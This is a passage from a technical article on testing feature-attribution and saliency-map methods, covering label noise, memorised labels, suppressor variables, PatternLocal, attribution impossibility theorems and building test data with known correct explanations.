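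The problem gets worse if the annotator records 120 of the 200 sofa dogs as cats. A classifier that gets every animal right then scores 94% on the recorded labels. One that calls every sofa dog a cat scores 96%, although its true accuracy is 90%. The worse classifier would also score higher on held-out data with the same pattern of errors. The correction for random errors doesn't help, because it assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the annotator's, and this classifier has learned the annotator's errors.

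*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) argues that the worst noise depends on the input, so tests that ignore the input are too optimistic. In its analysis, flipping labels does the most damage on examples that belong most clearly to their true class. There is also evidence from real data that wrong labels can change explanations. *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) examined models that predict which parts of a program contain bugs and found that inconsistent labels substantially changed the ranks of the three most important features.

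Researchers can also create a spurious correlation on purpose by reassigning labels so that a chosen feature predicts the class. When the label errors are accidental, a tester can still measure how much the network relies on a sofa by adding one to photographs that lack it and recording how the output changes, since this test uses no labels. The test shows whether the network relies on the sofa but not why, so someone has to look at the photographs again to find out whether labeling errors are the cause.

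### Errors that the network memorises

A network can also fit wrong labels that follow no pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels of CIFAR-10, the original dataset behind CIFAR-10N, with random ones and trained several standard networks without changing the training settings. One of these, a small version of Inception, reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, where chance is 10%. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but 85.75% on the test images.

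The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, where a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels for over a million images in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 networks could even fit labels for images made entirely of random pixels. Common techniques against memorisation, such as penalising large weights, did not reliably prevent it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the finding as a central puzzle about why networks do well on new data.

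When a network has memorised random labels, a faithful saliency map shows how it recognises one particular photograph. If a frog has the random label "truck" and the network recognises the picture by a bright leaf in the corner, the map should highlight the leaf. The leaf contains no information about trucks, and it might support "ship" after another random draw of labels.

The map also would not necessarily look like static. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that the weights of networks trained this way still align with the main directions of variation in the images. Training on random labels can even help a network learn a real task afterwards. An attribution map of such a network could therefore follow the frog's outline closely, which is one reason to use these networks as controls.

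Most practical cases fall between clean and random labels. Zhang and colleagues also replaced varying shares of the labels with random ones. The networks always fitted the training set perfectly, but test accuracy fell steadily as the share rose. They concluded that the networks captured whatever signal remained and fitted the rest by brute force. One network can therefore contain both a general rule about frogs and many exceptions to it. Maps for new images are a better guide to the rule than maps for training images, because a map for a mislabelled training image may show how the network recognises an exception.

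*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) located these exceptions within a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise. At each of the network's four stages, it measured the share of mislabelled images whose internal representation had moved towards the average for the wrong class. The share was 29.0% at the first stage and 99.7% at the last. Wrong labels may therefore affect maps from late layers, such as Grad-CAM maps, more than maps from early layers, but the experiment did not examine maps.

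### Similar maps from right and wrong labels

If memorised labels change what a network relies on, a strange-looking map might reveal a mislabelled training image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs on 8,600 images, with 10% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy was 93.2% on the training set, 91.7% on the validation set and 88% on the test set. The same kind of network trained on clean labels reached 94% on the test set.

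They then took images that one network was trained on with the correct labels and another with the wrong ones, and compared the two networks' maps. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods they tested. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods might be ineffective for finding mislabelled examples.

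That conclusion is fair for the task, but it does not show that the methods fail to reflect what the network learned. The network may not have learned many of the wrong labels. If it still classified a mislabelled bird as a bird, and used the beak to do it, a faithful map should hardly have changed.

The training accuracy gives some idea of how many wrong labels it ignored. Suppose the researchers measured it against the flipped labels, as is usual. If $c$ is the share of correct labels that the network fitted and $m$ is the share of wrong labels that it fitted, then

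$$0.9c + 0.1m = 0.932$$

Since $c$ can be at most 1, $m$ must be at least 0.32. The network therefore fitted at least about a third of the wrong labels, and possibly all of them. The reported range of similarities combines images for which the network predicted the true class with images for which it predicted the wrong label, and only the second group tests the methods.

Even in the second group, a faithful map might stay the same. A network that has learned to label one particular bird a dog may still rely on the beak, but with the opposite effect on its prediction. The gradient maps in this experiment used absolute values, which hide this reversal. If the class score near an image changes from $f$ to $-f$, the prediction reverses, but $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$ does not change at any pixel.

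The similarity measure is another reason for caution. In a different part of the study, the researchers compared gradient maps for pictures of clothing from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The maps had an SSIM of 0.70, although the correlation between their pixel rankings was 0.001. Maps can thus have a fairly high SSIM even when their pixel rankings are unrelated. SSIMs at the lower end of the range are weak evidence that the maps agreed, though 0.99 is harder to dismiss.

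The experiment would be more informative if it reported results separately for images on which the prediction changed, kept the signs of the scores, and masked the highlighted pixels to test them. Even so, it supports the practical advice not to search for wrong labels by looking at maps. The study's human participants rated a dog-breed classifier trained on wrong labels for its readiness for sale, and their median ratings were 1, 2 and 1 out of 5 for the three attribution methods. They had good reason to reject the classifier, but they relied mostly on its wrong predictions and not on the maps.

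*Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025) assumes the opposite, that noisy examples tend to have unusual attribution patterns because the network needs irrelevant features to fit them. This is plausible for labels that the network has memorised, but there is no reason to expect it for labels that the network has ignored. The two positions may therefore be compatible, and an experiment that recorded which wrong labels the network had fitted could show whether they are.

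### Recent experiments that vary the noise

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 vary the amount of label noise and then measure whether attributions are correct. The two that come closest are about decision trees and molecules, and neither answers the question for deep image classifiers.

Ayad and colleagues also tested six attribution methods on the trees, including LIME and several versions of SHAP. In their tests, noise had the least effect on LIME and a related method, but both gave too much importance to irrelevant features. Their stability is a weak reason to use them, since a method that always gives two features similar scores is also stable. Noise had the most effect on Tree Interpreter, which adds up each feature's contribution along the path through a tree, and Ayad and colleagues advise against using it on very noisy data.

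However, these comparisons are flawed because Ayad and colleagues derived the expected answer from the original rule at every noise level. With 50% of the labels flipped, one tree used only the irrelevant feature, so a method that correctly reported this would have counted as wrong. The results at 25% are more useful because most of the trees still followed the rule.

In the other study, *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, Khasanova and Tetko (2026) trained a deep network on about 5,000 molecules to predict which ones cause mutations in bacteria. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels and measured how far five attribution methods disagreed about the same molecules. With clean labels, the network's AUROC was 0.85. As noise lowered the AUROC, the disagreement grew gradually, then rose sharply near 0.65. They call this an "explainability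 cliff".

The experiment gives good reason to check a classifier before interpreting its maps, but agreement between methods does not show that they are faithful to the classifier. Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT, whose calculations are closely related, continued to agree with one another at every noise level, even at 50%, where a label is as likely to be flipped as correct and so carries no information about mutations. Most of the growing disagreement came from comparisons with Grad-CAM and with occlusion, which masks one symbol of the molecule's formula at a time.

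Part of the rise may also come from how Khasanova and Tetko prepared the maps. They rescaled each molecule's scores to a range of 0 to 1 before comparing them. When a network has learned little, its scores can all be small, and rescaling them magnifies differences that hardly affect the output. In an example with an AUROC of 0.66, the maps still highlighted the ring of atoms known to cause mutations, but with weaker scores and an extra carbon atom. This looks more like a gradual decline than a point at which explanations stop working.

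Related work studies networks that first predict named concepts, such as "has a striped wing", and then use them to predict the class. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) flipped 10 to 40% of the concept labels and found that a different training objective preserved concept quality better than the standard one. Its results concern how well the network predicts concepts, so they can't be applied to attribution maps.

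### Relabelling and choosing cases to explain

Relabeling a random sample of the test images is the most useful thing a tester can do, ideally with labelers who can see neither the old label nor the classifier's prediction. If they check 400 images and find 40 wrong labels, the estimated flip rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 13%. For a measured accuracy of 0.86, the inverted formula then gives a true accuracy between 0.92 and 0.99.

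Scoring the classifier directly on the relabelled images is simpler and often better. If it is right on 380 of the 400 images, its accuracy is 0.95, with an interval from about 0.93 to 0.97. This estimate is more precise than the formula's and doesn't assume that the classifier and the annotators make independent errors. The formula is still useful when the tester has a flip rate from an earlier audit but can't relabel the images at hand.

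The tester should also compare flip rates between groups to look for a pattern. In the original sofa example, a third of the sofa photographs recorded as cats show dogs, while none of the other photographs recorded as cats do. An overall flip rate of 5% would not show this difference between the groups.

The same problem affects automatic correction. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes a method that uses a table of flip rates between classes. If $q_i$ is the network's probability for the true class $i$, and $T_{ij}$ is the probability that annotators record class $i$ as class $j$, the predicted probability of the recorded label $j$ is

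$$r_j = \sum_i q_i T_{ij}$$

Training compares $r$ with the recorded labels, so the network can predict the true class without being penalized for the annotators' expected errors. In the sofa example, the table would contain a 10% chance that a dog is recorded as a cat. The actual rate is 50% for dogs on sofas and zero for dogs elsewhere, so the sofa would still help to predict the recorded label after this correction.

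When there are too many training labels to check, a ranking can help researchers decide which to check first. Adebayo and colleagues ranked training examples by self-influence, which estimates how much training on an example reduces the loss on that example. To find a mislabelled image, they had to check 11% of the training set on average, compared with about half in a random order. They tried only 50 cases and asked for more testing. In CIFAR-10N, *Fisher Rank Inflation* ranked examples by their contribution to a measure of memorisation, and 94.4% of the top 100 were mislabelled. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that how well such searches work depends on exactly how the researcher defines influence, so testing a ranking on some deliberately flipped labels first is worthwhile.

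Deleting the suspicious examples without looking at them is risky. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) note in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* that images with middling class scores may include many mislabelled ones, but also correctly labelled ones that contradict a spurious pattern. The 100 correctly labelled sofa dogs are of the second kind. If a filter removed them, every remaining sofa photograph would be labelled "cat", and the sofa would predict the label perfectly.

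If relabelling the training data is not feasible, the tester can evaluate maps only on test images with verified labels. This prevents a wrong label from leading the tester to expect a map to highlight a cat in a picture of a dog. If the images are all easy ones on which every annotator agreed, the results will be weak evidence about blurred or unusual photographs. Verified test labels do not change what the classifier learned in training, so a map that highlights the sofa in a correctly labelled picture of a dog may still accurately show what the classifier used.

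## Deciding what a correct explanation should highlight

The map that highlights the sofa is correct for a developer who wants to know how the network works, but wrong for someone who wants to know what distinguishes cats from dogs. A tester has to choose between these aims before testing a method, since a method that serves one can fail the other.

### Reliance and association

Under what could be called the reliance standard, a map is correct if it highlights the features that the classifier relies on. Most attribution methods aim for this, openly or not, according to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023). In a linear model, these are the features with nonzero weights. The paper does not define them for more complex models, but a tester can count a feature as relied on if changing it alone changes the output.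 The reliance standard suits debugging, where the developer wants to know what would happen if a feature changed, disappeared or broke.

The association standard requires a highlighted feature to be statistically associated with the class. Its main defenders are Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, who call the requirement the statistical association property. A method has the property if, for every feature $j$,

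$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $X_j$ is its value and $Y$ is the class. The right-hand side means that the feature and the class are statistically dependent, so knowing the feature's value changes the class probabilities. The implication holds in only one direction, so a method may leave out associated features, for example because the classifier ignores them, but it must not highlight an unassociated one.

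The argument for the property is about how people read maps. If the map for a classifier of a neurological disease highlights a brain region, researchers will discuss that region as a correlate of the disease, or even a cause. Anyone who uses maps to learn about the data therefore needs the property. Haufe and colleagues argue that debugging needs it too. A radiologist will distrust a model if its map highlights tissue they know is unrelated to cancer, but this check doesn't work if a good model can produce such a map.

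The standards give different verdicts in only some cases:

| Feature | Relied on | Associated with the class | Reliance standard | Association standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, in a classifier that recognises it | yes | yes | highlight | may highlight |
| Hospital tag, in a classifier that reads it | yes | yes | highlight | may highlight |
| Hospital tag, in a classifier that ignores it | no | yes | do not highlight | may highlight |
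| Suppressor | yes | no | highlight | do not highlight |

The third row shows why the association property is not enough to make an explanation correct. A program that ignored the classifier and scored each feature by its correlation with the label would have the property, but it would highlight the tag whether or not the classifier used it. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

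Whether a map meets the association standard also depends on whether $Y$ is the recorded label or the true one. In the sofa example, sofas are associated with the recorded label "cat" but not with being a cat, so a map that highlights the sofa meets the standard only if $Y$ is the recorded label.

### A useful feature that says nothing about the class

The real conflict is over suppressors, in the last row. The smallest example has two features:

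$$x_1 = z + n_1, \qquad x_2 = n_2$$

The class $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are Gaussian noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example of how this arises, in which $x_1$ could be a recording from a brain region where seizures occur and $x_2$ a recording from a probe elsewhere that picks up only the noise.

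The values of $x_2$ have the same distribution in both classes, so a classifier that sees only $x_2$ is right half the time. A classifier that sees both features can do better than one that sees only $x_1$. Rescaling a linear score does not change its decisions, so the weight on $x_1$ can be set to 1. The score is then

$$x_1 + w_2x_2 = z + (n_1 + w_2 n_2)$$

and the best $w_2$ is the one that makes the noise in brackets smallest. Its variance is

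$$s_1^2 + 2w_2\,c\,s_1s_2 + w_2^2s_2^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w_2$ to zero gives $w_2 = -c\,s_1/s_2$. The best weights are therefore proportional to $(1,\,-c\,s_1/s_2)$, and the remaining noise has variance $s_1^2(1-c^2)$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{s_1\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right)$$

With $s_1=1$ and $c=0.8$, accuracy rises from $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$ for $x_1$ alone to $\Phi(1/0.6)=95.2\%$ for both features.

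The suppressor can get the largest score in magnitude on the map. Let $s_2$ also be 1, so that the classifier computes $x_1-0.8x_2$, and take an example of class $-1$ with $n_1=1.4$ and $n_2=1.5$. Then $x_1=0.4$ and $x_2=1.5$. Although $x_1$ alone suggests class $+1$, the classifier's score is $0.4-1.2=-0.8$, so it correctly predicts class $-1$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives $x_1$ a score of 0.4 and $x_2$ a score of $-1.2$. This is right under the reliance standard, since setting $x_2$ to zero would reverse the prediction, but the score for $x_2$ is a false positive under the association standard.

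The classifier's output is also statistically independent of $x_2$. The covariance of $x_2$ with $x_1-0.8x_2$ is $0.8-0.8=0$, and because the noise is Gaussian, zero covariance implies independence. Yet editing $x_2$ in any one example, while leaving $x_1$ alone, changes the output.

The bowl of flour works the same way. A heavier bowl raises both the total and the bowl's weight, so the calculated weight of the flour stays the same. But if someone writes down the wrong weight for the bowl, the result is wrong. Haufe and colleagues take such cases as a reason to doubt that "using a feature" is a clear idea. It seems clear enough as long as the tester says whether they mean a change in the world, which affects everything connected to the feature, or an edit to one number in the input.

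Suppressors are easy to misread. In an example from *Scrutinizing XAI*, a disease is equally common in both sexes, but the normal level of its blood marker differs between them. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees sex highlighted may well conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

### Which methods highlight suppressors

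*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how a range of methods behave on this same two-feature problem. When the noises are correlated, the gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give $x_2$ a nonzero score. Layer-wise relevance propagation also does this in its usual forms. The paper's printed formula for Integrated Gradients contains squares that a linear function cannot produce. The correct score is $w_2(x_2-x_2')$, which is also nonzero unless $x_2$ equals its baseline.

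Methods that measure how much a model's performance drops when a feature is disrupted also rate $x_2$ as important. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature across the examples and records the drop in accuracy. Shuffling $x_2$ replaces the useful noise reading with an unrelated one, and accuracy falls from 95.2% to 78.3%. The Deletion test would also give a higher score to a map that ranks $x_2$ highly, so a tester can't use it to decide between the two standards.

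A few methods give $x_2$ a score of exactly zero. The pattern method calculates the covariance between a linear model's output and each feature, which in the example is 1.36 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Another method plots the model's average output among examples that share a value of $x_2$, and in the example this average is the same at every value. These methods all use the training data as well as the model, but using the data doesn't guarantee a score of zero. One version of SHAP uses the data to fill in absent features with values that fit the present ones, and it still gives the suppressor $x_2$ a nonzero score, because $x_2$ changes the expected output once $x_1$ is known.

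The benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI* shows the same division on small images. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected two blobs, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A strong noise pattern unrelated to the class affected both upper corners, so a linear classifier could use the upper right corner to remove noise from the upper left. At the clearest signal level, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation, among others, gave substantial scores to the upper right corner. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation scored it much higher than the lower left corner, which carried class information and no noise pattern.

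The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each method separated class-related pixels from the rest. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, while the pattern method and its extensions to neural networks came close to 1. When the images contained no class information, every method performed at chance.

The two neural-network extensions scored best, but the maps they produced for single images looked almost the same as their average over the whole data set and barely resembled the image in question. Wilming and colleagues infer that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps. A developer can use such maps to learn about the data, but will learn little from them about why the classifier got one particular image wrong.

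### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues tried to remove suppressors from explanations of single predictions by non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

1. Use LIME or a similar method to fit a linear model with weights $w$ to the classifier near the input.
2. Take the training examples, with more weight on those close to the input, and calculate the linear model's output $\tilde y = w\cdot x$ for each.
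3. Give each feature the score

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda}$$

where the covariance and variance use the weights from step 2, and $\lambda$ is a constant that stabilises the result when there are few nearby examples. A feature therefore gets a high score if it varies along with the local model's output in the real data. A feature that the local model only subtracts should drop out.

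They illustrate this with three features, $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are now independent Gaussian variables. The class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. An ideal classifier computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)=s_1s_2$. Its gradient is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1-s_2)$, so gradient-based methods usually give the suppressor $x_3$ a nonzero score. The covariance of $x_3$ with the local model's output is proportional to $w_1-w_2+w_3$. When the weights equal the gradient, this is always $s_2-s_1+(s_1-s_2)=0$, so PatternLocal gives $x_3$ a score of zero.

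The derivation is presented as valid for any weighting by distance, but it uses the covariances of the whole data set. The result changes if only close examples count. Suppose $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ all have a standard deviation of 1, the weights follow a Gaussian curve with the same width, and the input has $s_1=1$ and $s_2=0$. The gradient is then $(0,1,1)$, and PatternLocal's scores are proportional to $(1,5,2)$. The suppressor's score is still 40% of that of $x_2$. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the scores approach the gradient and the correction disappears. A user therefore has to choose between removing suppressors and describing the model close to the input.

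This example also shows a gap in the association property. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is associated with the class by itself, because knowing $s_1$ without $s_2$ leaves the odds even. Taken literally, the property would forbid highlighting any of the three features, although two of them together largely determine the class. Problems of this kind need a version of the property for groups of features. One could require that a highlighted feature belong to a smallest group associated with the class. That group is $x_1$ and $x_2$ in this example and $x_1$ alone in the earlier one, so neither suppressor could be highlighted.

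On XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of simple shapes hidden in noise, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the class depended on combinations of shapes or when the shapes moved around. In the hardest case, with moving shapes and smooth background noise, simple edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better.

The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were weaker. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the longest possible distance. When they counted every region, PatternLocal scored 0.166, worse than Integrated Gradients at 0.101 and even an edge detector at 0.131. When they counted only scores above 0.9, PatternLocal did best at 0.102, and the next-best method scored 0.158. Even then, 83% of PatternLocal's attribution lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, though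 the latter figure varied widely between images.

PatternLocal's settings, including the width of the neighbourhood, were tuned on validation images with known answers, which are not available for real scans. The method also needs training images in which a given position shows roughly the same thing in every image. That is a reasonable requirement for brain scans but not for holiday photographs.

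### The case for highlighting suppressors

Someone who holds the reliance standard can reply that nothing needed to be removed, because the classifier in the two-feature example uses $x_2$ and a map that highlights $x_2$ describes the classifier faithfully. On this view, a reader who concludes that $x_2$ differs between the classes has misread the map.

The classifier's dependence on $x_2$ has practical consequences. If the probe that supplies $x_2$ breaks and sends random readings, accuracy falls to 78.3%, which is lower than if the classifier had been trained without the probe. The same happens at a new hospital where the probe works but its noise is unrelated to the noise in $x_1$. A developer whose map showed zero for $x_2$ would have no warning of either problem.

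Haufe and colleagues partly accept this. They say that a developer may want to know every feature the model uses, for example to remove the unused ones, and that no single explanation can serve developers, doctors and regulators at once. But they object that the map does not show how or why the model uses a feature. A hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex may be using a link between sex and recorded job performance, or it may be removing an effect of sex from another feature, such as a test score. A regulator would judge these cases very differently, but the attribution can be the same in both.

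The objection is correct, but it seems a better reason to add a measurement than to remove the feature from the map. When features are columns in a table, a tester can check whether each highlighted column is associated with the class in the data. If the model relies on a column that has no such association, the column is probably a suppressor, unless it works in combination with another column. This check is much harder for images, because the same pixel shows different things in different photographs.

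Neither standard shows what to change in the world. A classifier may be right to rely on a symptom that is strongly associated with a disease, but treating the symptom won't necessarily cure the disease. Deciding what to change requires knowledge of causes, which neither the classifier nor its training data provides by itself.

### Equal attributions for different behaviour

A tester who chooses the reliance standard still has to say which changes to a feature count. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some popular methods can produce scores that are useless as evidence about the effect of small changes to a feature's present value.

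Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. Let $\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j$ be the score of feature $j$ for model $f$ at input $x$, where the baseline $\mu$ may be a single input or a whole distribution. Completeness means, as it did for Integrated Gradients, that the scores add up to the output minus its average over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

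A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, $f(x)=\sum_j f^{(j)}(x_j)$, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone:

$$\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = \Phi(f^{(j)},\mu_j,x_j)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the baseline for feature $j$. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

Four functions of a single feature are enough to show the problem. If the input is $x=2$ and the baseline is 0, every complete method must give the feature the score $f(2)-f(0)$, because it is the only feature.

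| Function, for $x\ge 0$ | Score at $x=2$ | Effect of a small increase in $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| A: $x$ | 2 | output rises |
| B: $3x-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 2 | output falls |
| C: $2x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 2 | no change |
| D: $1+\lvert x-1\rvert$ | 0 | output rises |

Functions A, B and C have the same score but behave differently near 2. Functions A and D are identical from 1 upwards, yet one gets a score of 2 and the other 0. A small neural network can represent all four.

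Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general result by treating the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user wants to decide between two kinds of behaviour within a distance $\delta$ of the feature's present value. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability that depends only on what they saw. The test's specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all the models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all the models for which the alternative is true. Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. The theorem states that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can do better than

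$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is what guessing achieves. It assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks are, and that part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about.

The proof generalises the table:

1. Choose any behaviour within $\delta$ of the present value, such as rising, and let the model depend on no other feature.
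2. Leave that range alone and bend the function further away, where part of the baseline lies. This raises or lowers the average output over the baseline, and so moves the score to any number $\phi$.
3. Do the same for the opposite behaviour, with the same $\phi$.
4. The two models now have identical attributions, since completeness and linearity force the scores of all the other features to zero. The user must therefore reject the null hypothesis with the same probability $p$ for both models. The specificity is at most $1-p$ and the sensitivity is at most $p$.

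This result describes the worst case, and networks trained on real data might avoid it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular data sets and three image data sets. They measured how each output responded to 20 values of a feature within 10% of its range, then tested whether the attributions could predict the response. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, each feature in the image tests was a single pixel. An X-ray tag covers hundreds, so a method could be poor at predicting the effect of one pixel and still be useful for the whole tag.

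### What the theorems leave open

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy, give no guarantee about the model's behaviour near the input. Sarpong and Commey overstate this result when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every model or method. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour. The gradient is by definition reliable for sufficiently small changes, though it fails for larger ones. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME is not complete in general. Knowledge about how the model was trained could rule out the functions on which the methods fail, although nobody has shown that ordinary training does so.

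The equal scores in the table are also correct for someone who asks why the output at $x=2$ is 2 higher than at $x=0$, since the difference is 2 for A, B and C. But the score can mislead a user who takes it as evidence about some other change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival measure. The criteria may have had no effect, but function D shows that a score of zero cannot establish this.

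Users of Integrated Gradients can choose a baseline that fits their question. Suppose the input is a tagged X-ray and the baseline is the same X-ray with the tag painted over. Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to every pixel that is the same in both images, so the scores of the tag's pixels add up to the effect of removing the tag. But subtracting the classifier's outputs for the two images gives the same number without any attribution method.

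That is the general reason why repeated queries can do better. The behaviour of a model near an input consists of its outputs near that input, and a tester can simply look at them. Suppose that changing a feature within a range of width $\delta$ moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range, and that the slope is never steeper than $L$. The output can't jump up and back, so it must differ from its starting value over a stretch at least $\varepsilon/L$ long. A random query lands there with probability at least $q=\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and $n$ queries find the change with probability at least

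$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If the model ignores the feature, no query will show a change, so there are no false alarms. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, $q$ is 0.2, and eleven queries detect the change more than 90% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels and the same size of change, 90% sensitivity is calculated to take roughly 20,000 queries. Blind search over a whole photograph is therefore impractical, but testing a specific change, such as pasting in a hospital tag, takes few queries.

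### Writing down the standard

Haufe and colleagues complain that researchers usually design an attribution method first and then look for purposes it might serve. They recommend the opposite order: find out what the users need to know, turn that into a formal requirement, choose or design a method for it, and only then test the method on data with known answers. A tester who is working with existing methods can follow the same order by writing the requirement down before producing any maps. Two examples, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

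| | Debugging a network that reads hand X-rays | Learning which brain regions differ in a disease |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the hospital tag affect the "pre-puberty" probability? | Which regions are associated with the diagnosis? |
| Unit | The whole tag, compared with patches of the same size | Anatomical regions |
| Check without maps | Add the tag to 1,000 untagged images and record the change | Compare patients with healthy people in new scans |
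| Label | None needed | Diagnosis confirmed by a second doctor |
| "Highlighted" means | Mean absolute score above that of 95% of the other patches | Among the five highest-scoring regions |
| The map is wrong if | The tag changes the probability by over 0.1 and the map does not highlight it, or by under 0.01 and the map does | A highlighted region does not differ between the groups |
| Suppressors | Should be highlighted | Should not be highlighted |

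In the debugging example, the tester does not count the map as right or wrong if the measured effect is between 0.01 and 0.1. Without this gap, a tiny difference in the measured effect could change the verdict on a map from correct to incorrect.

The document should also record the settings of the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey reduce these to five choices: how the method defines the model's output when a feature is absent, which reference input it compares against, what path it follows between the reference and the input, how it generates altered copies, and what quantity it passes back through the network. Few methods involve all five. The reference and the path matter most for Integrated Gradients, and the way of generating copies matters most for LIME.

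Testers should choose the score cut-off and the measure before producing any maps, because a tester who has already seen the maps can nearly always find a reasonable-sounding standard that the favourite method meets. In the brain-scan results, for example, counting all scores puts PatternLocal behind Integrated Gradients, while counting only those above 0.9 puts it ahead on one measure and still behind on the other. There are decent arguments for each of these choices.

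## Building test data with a known correct explanation

Even with a written standard, a tester can't tell whether an explanation map is correct without knowing which features the classifier relies on. This is hard to find out for a classifier trained on ordinary data. Researchers therefore build data on which a classifier can succeed only by using features they chose in advance. If it succeeds, they know where the high scores should be in a correct map.

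A network may not use an added feature even if that feature predicts the label perfectly. Suppose a tester stamps a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer. A network trained on these images may use the watermark, or it may use the tumours and ignore the watermark, and a faithful map would look different in each case. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) removes this ambiguity by first making the tumours a poor predictor of the label.

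### Reassigning the labels

For data with two classes, the procedure has five steps:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise.
2. Alter part of the image in a way that depends on the new label. For example, stamp a watermark on every image whose new label is "cancer" and leave the others alone. Zhou and colleagues call such a change a manipulation.
3. Train a network on the altered images and the new labels.
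4. Measure its accuracy on test images prepared in the same way, and accept it only if it beats the best accuracy possible without the manipulation.
5. Run the attribution method and measure how much of the attribution falls where the manipulation could have changed the image.

A network that ignores the watermark can at best recognise the original class of every image, which matches the new label 80% of the time if $r$ is 0.8. In general, its highest possible accuracy is $\max(r, 1-r)$, because it can learn to give the opposite answer when most of the labels are flipped. Accuracy has to be measured on test images, since networks can memorise even random labels on their training images.

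Suppose the network gets 190 of 200 test images right. If its true accuracy were at the 80% ceiling, the probability of doing at least this well by luck would be

$$P(X \ge 190) = \sum_{i=190}^{200}\binom{200}{i}\,0.8^{i}\,0.2^{200-i}$$

which is below 0.00000001, so the network must use the watermark. A network that got 168 right would also be above the ceiling, at 84%, but luck would produce such a score about 9% of the time, and the tester should not accept it.

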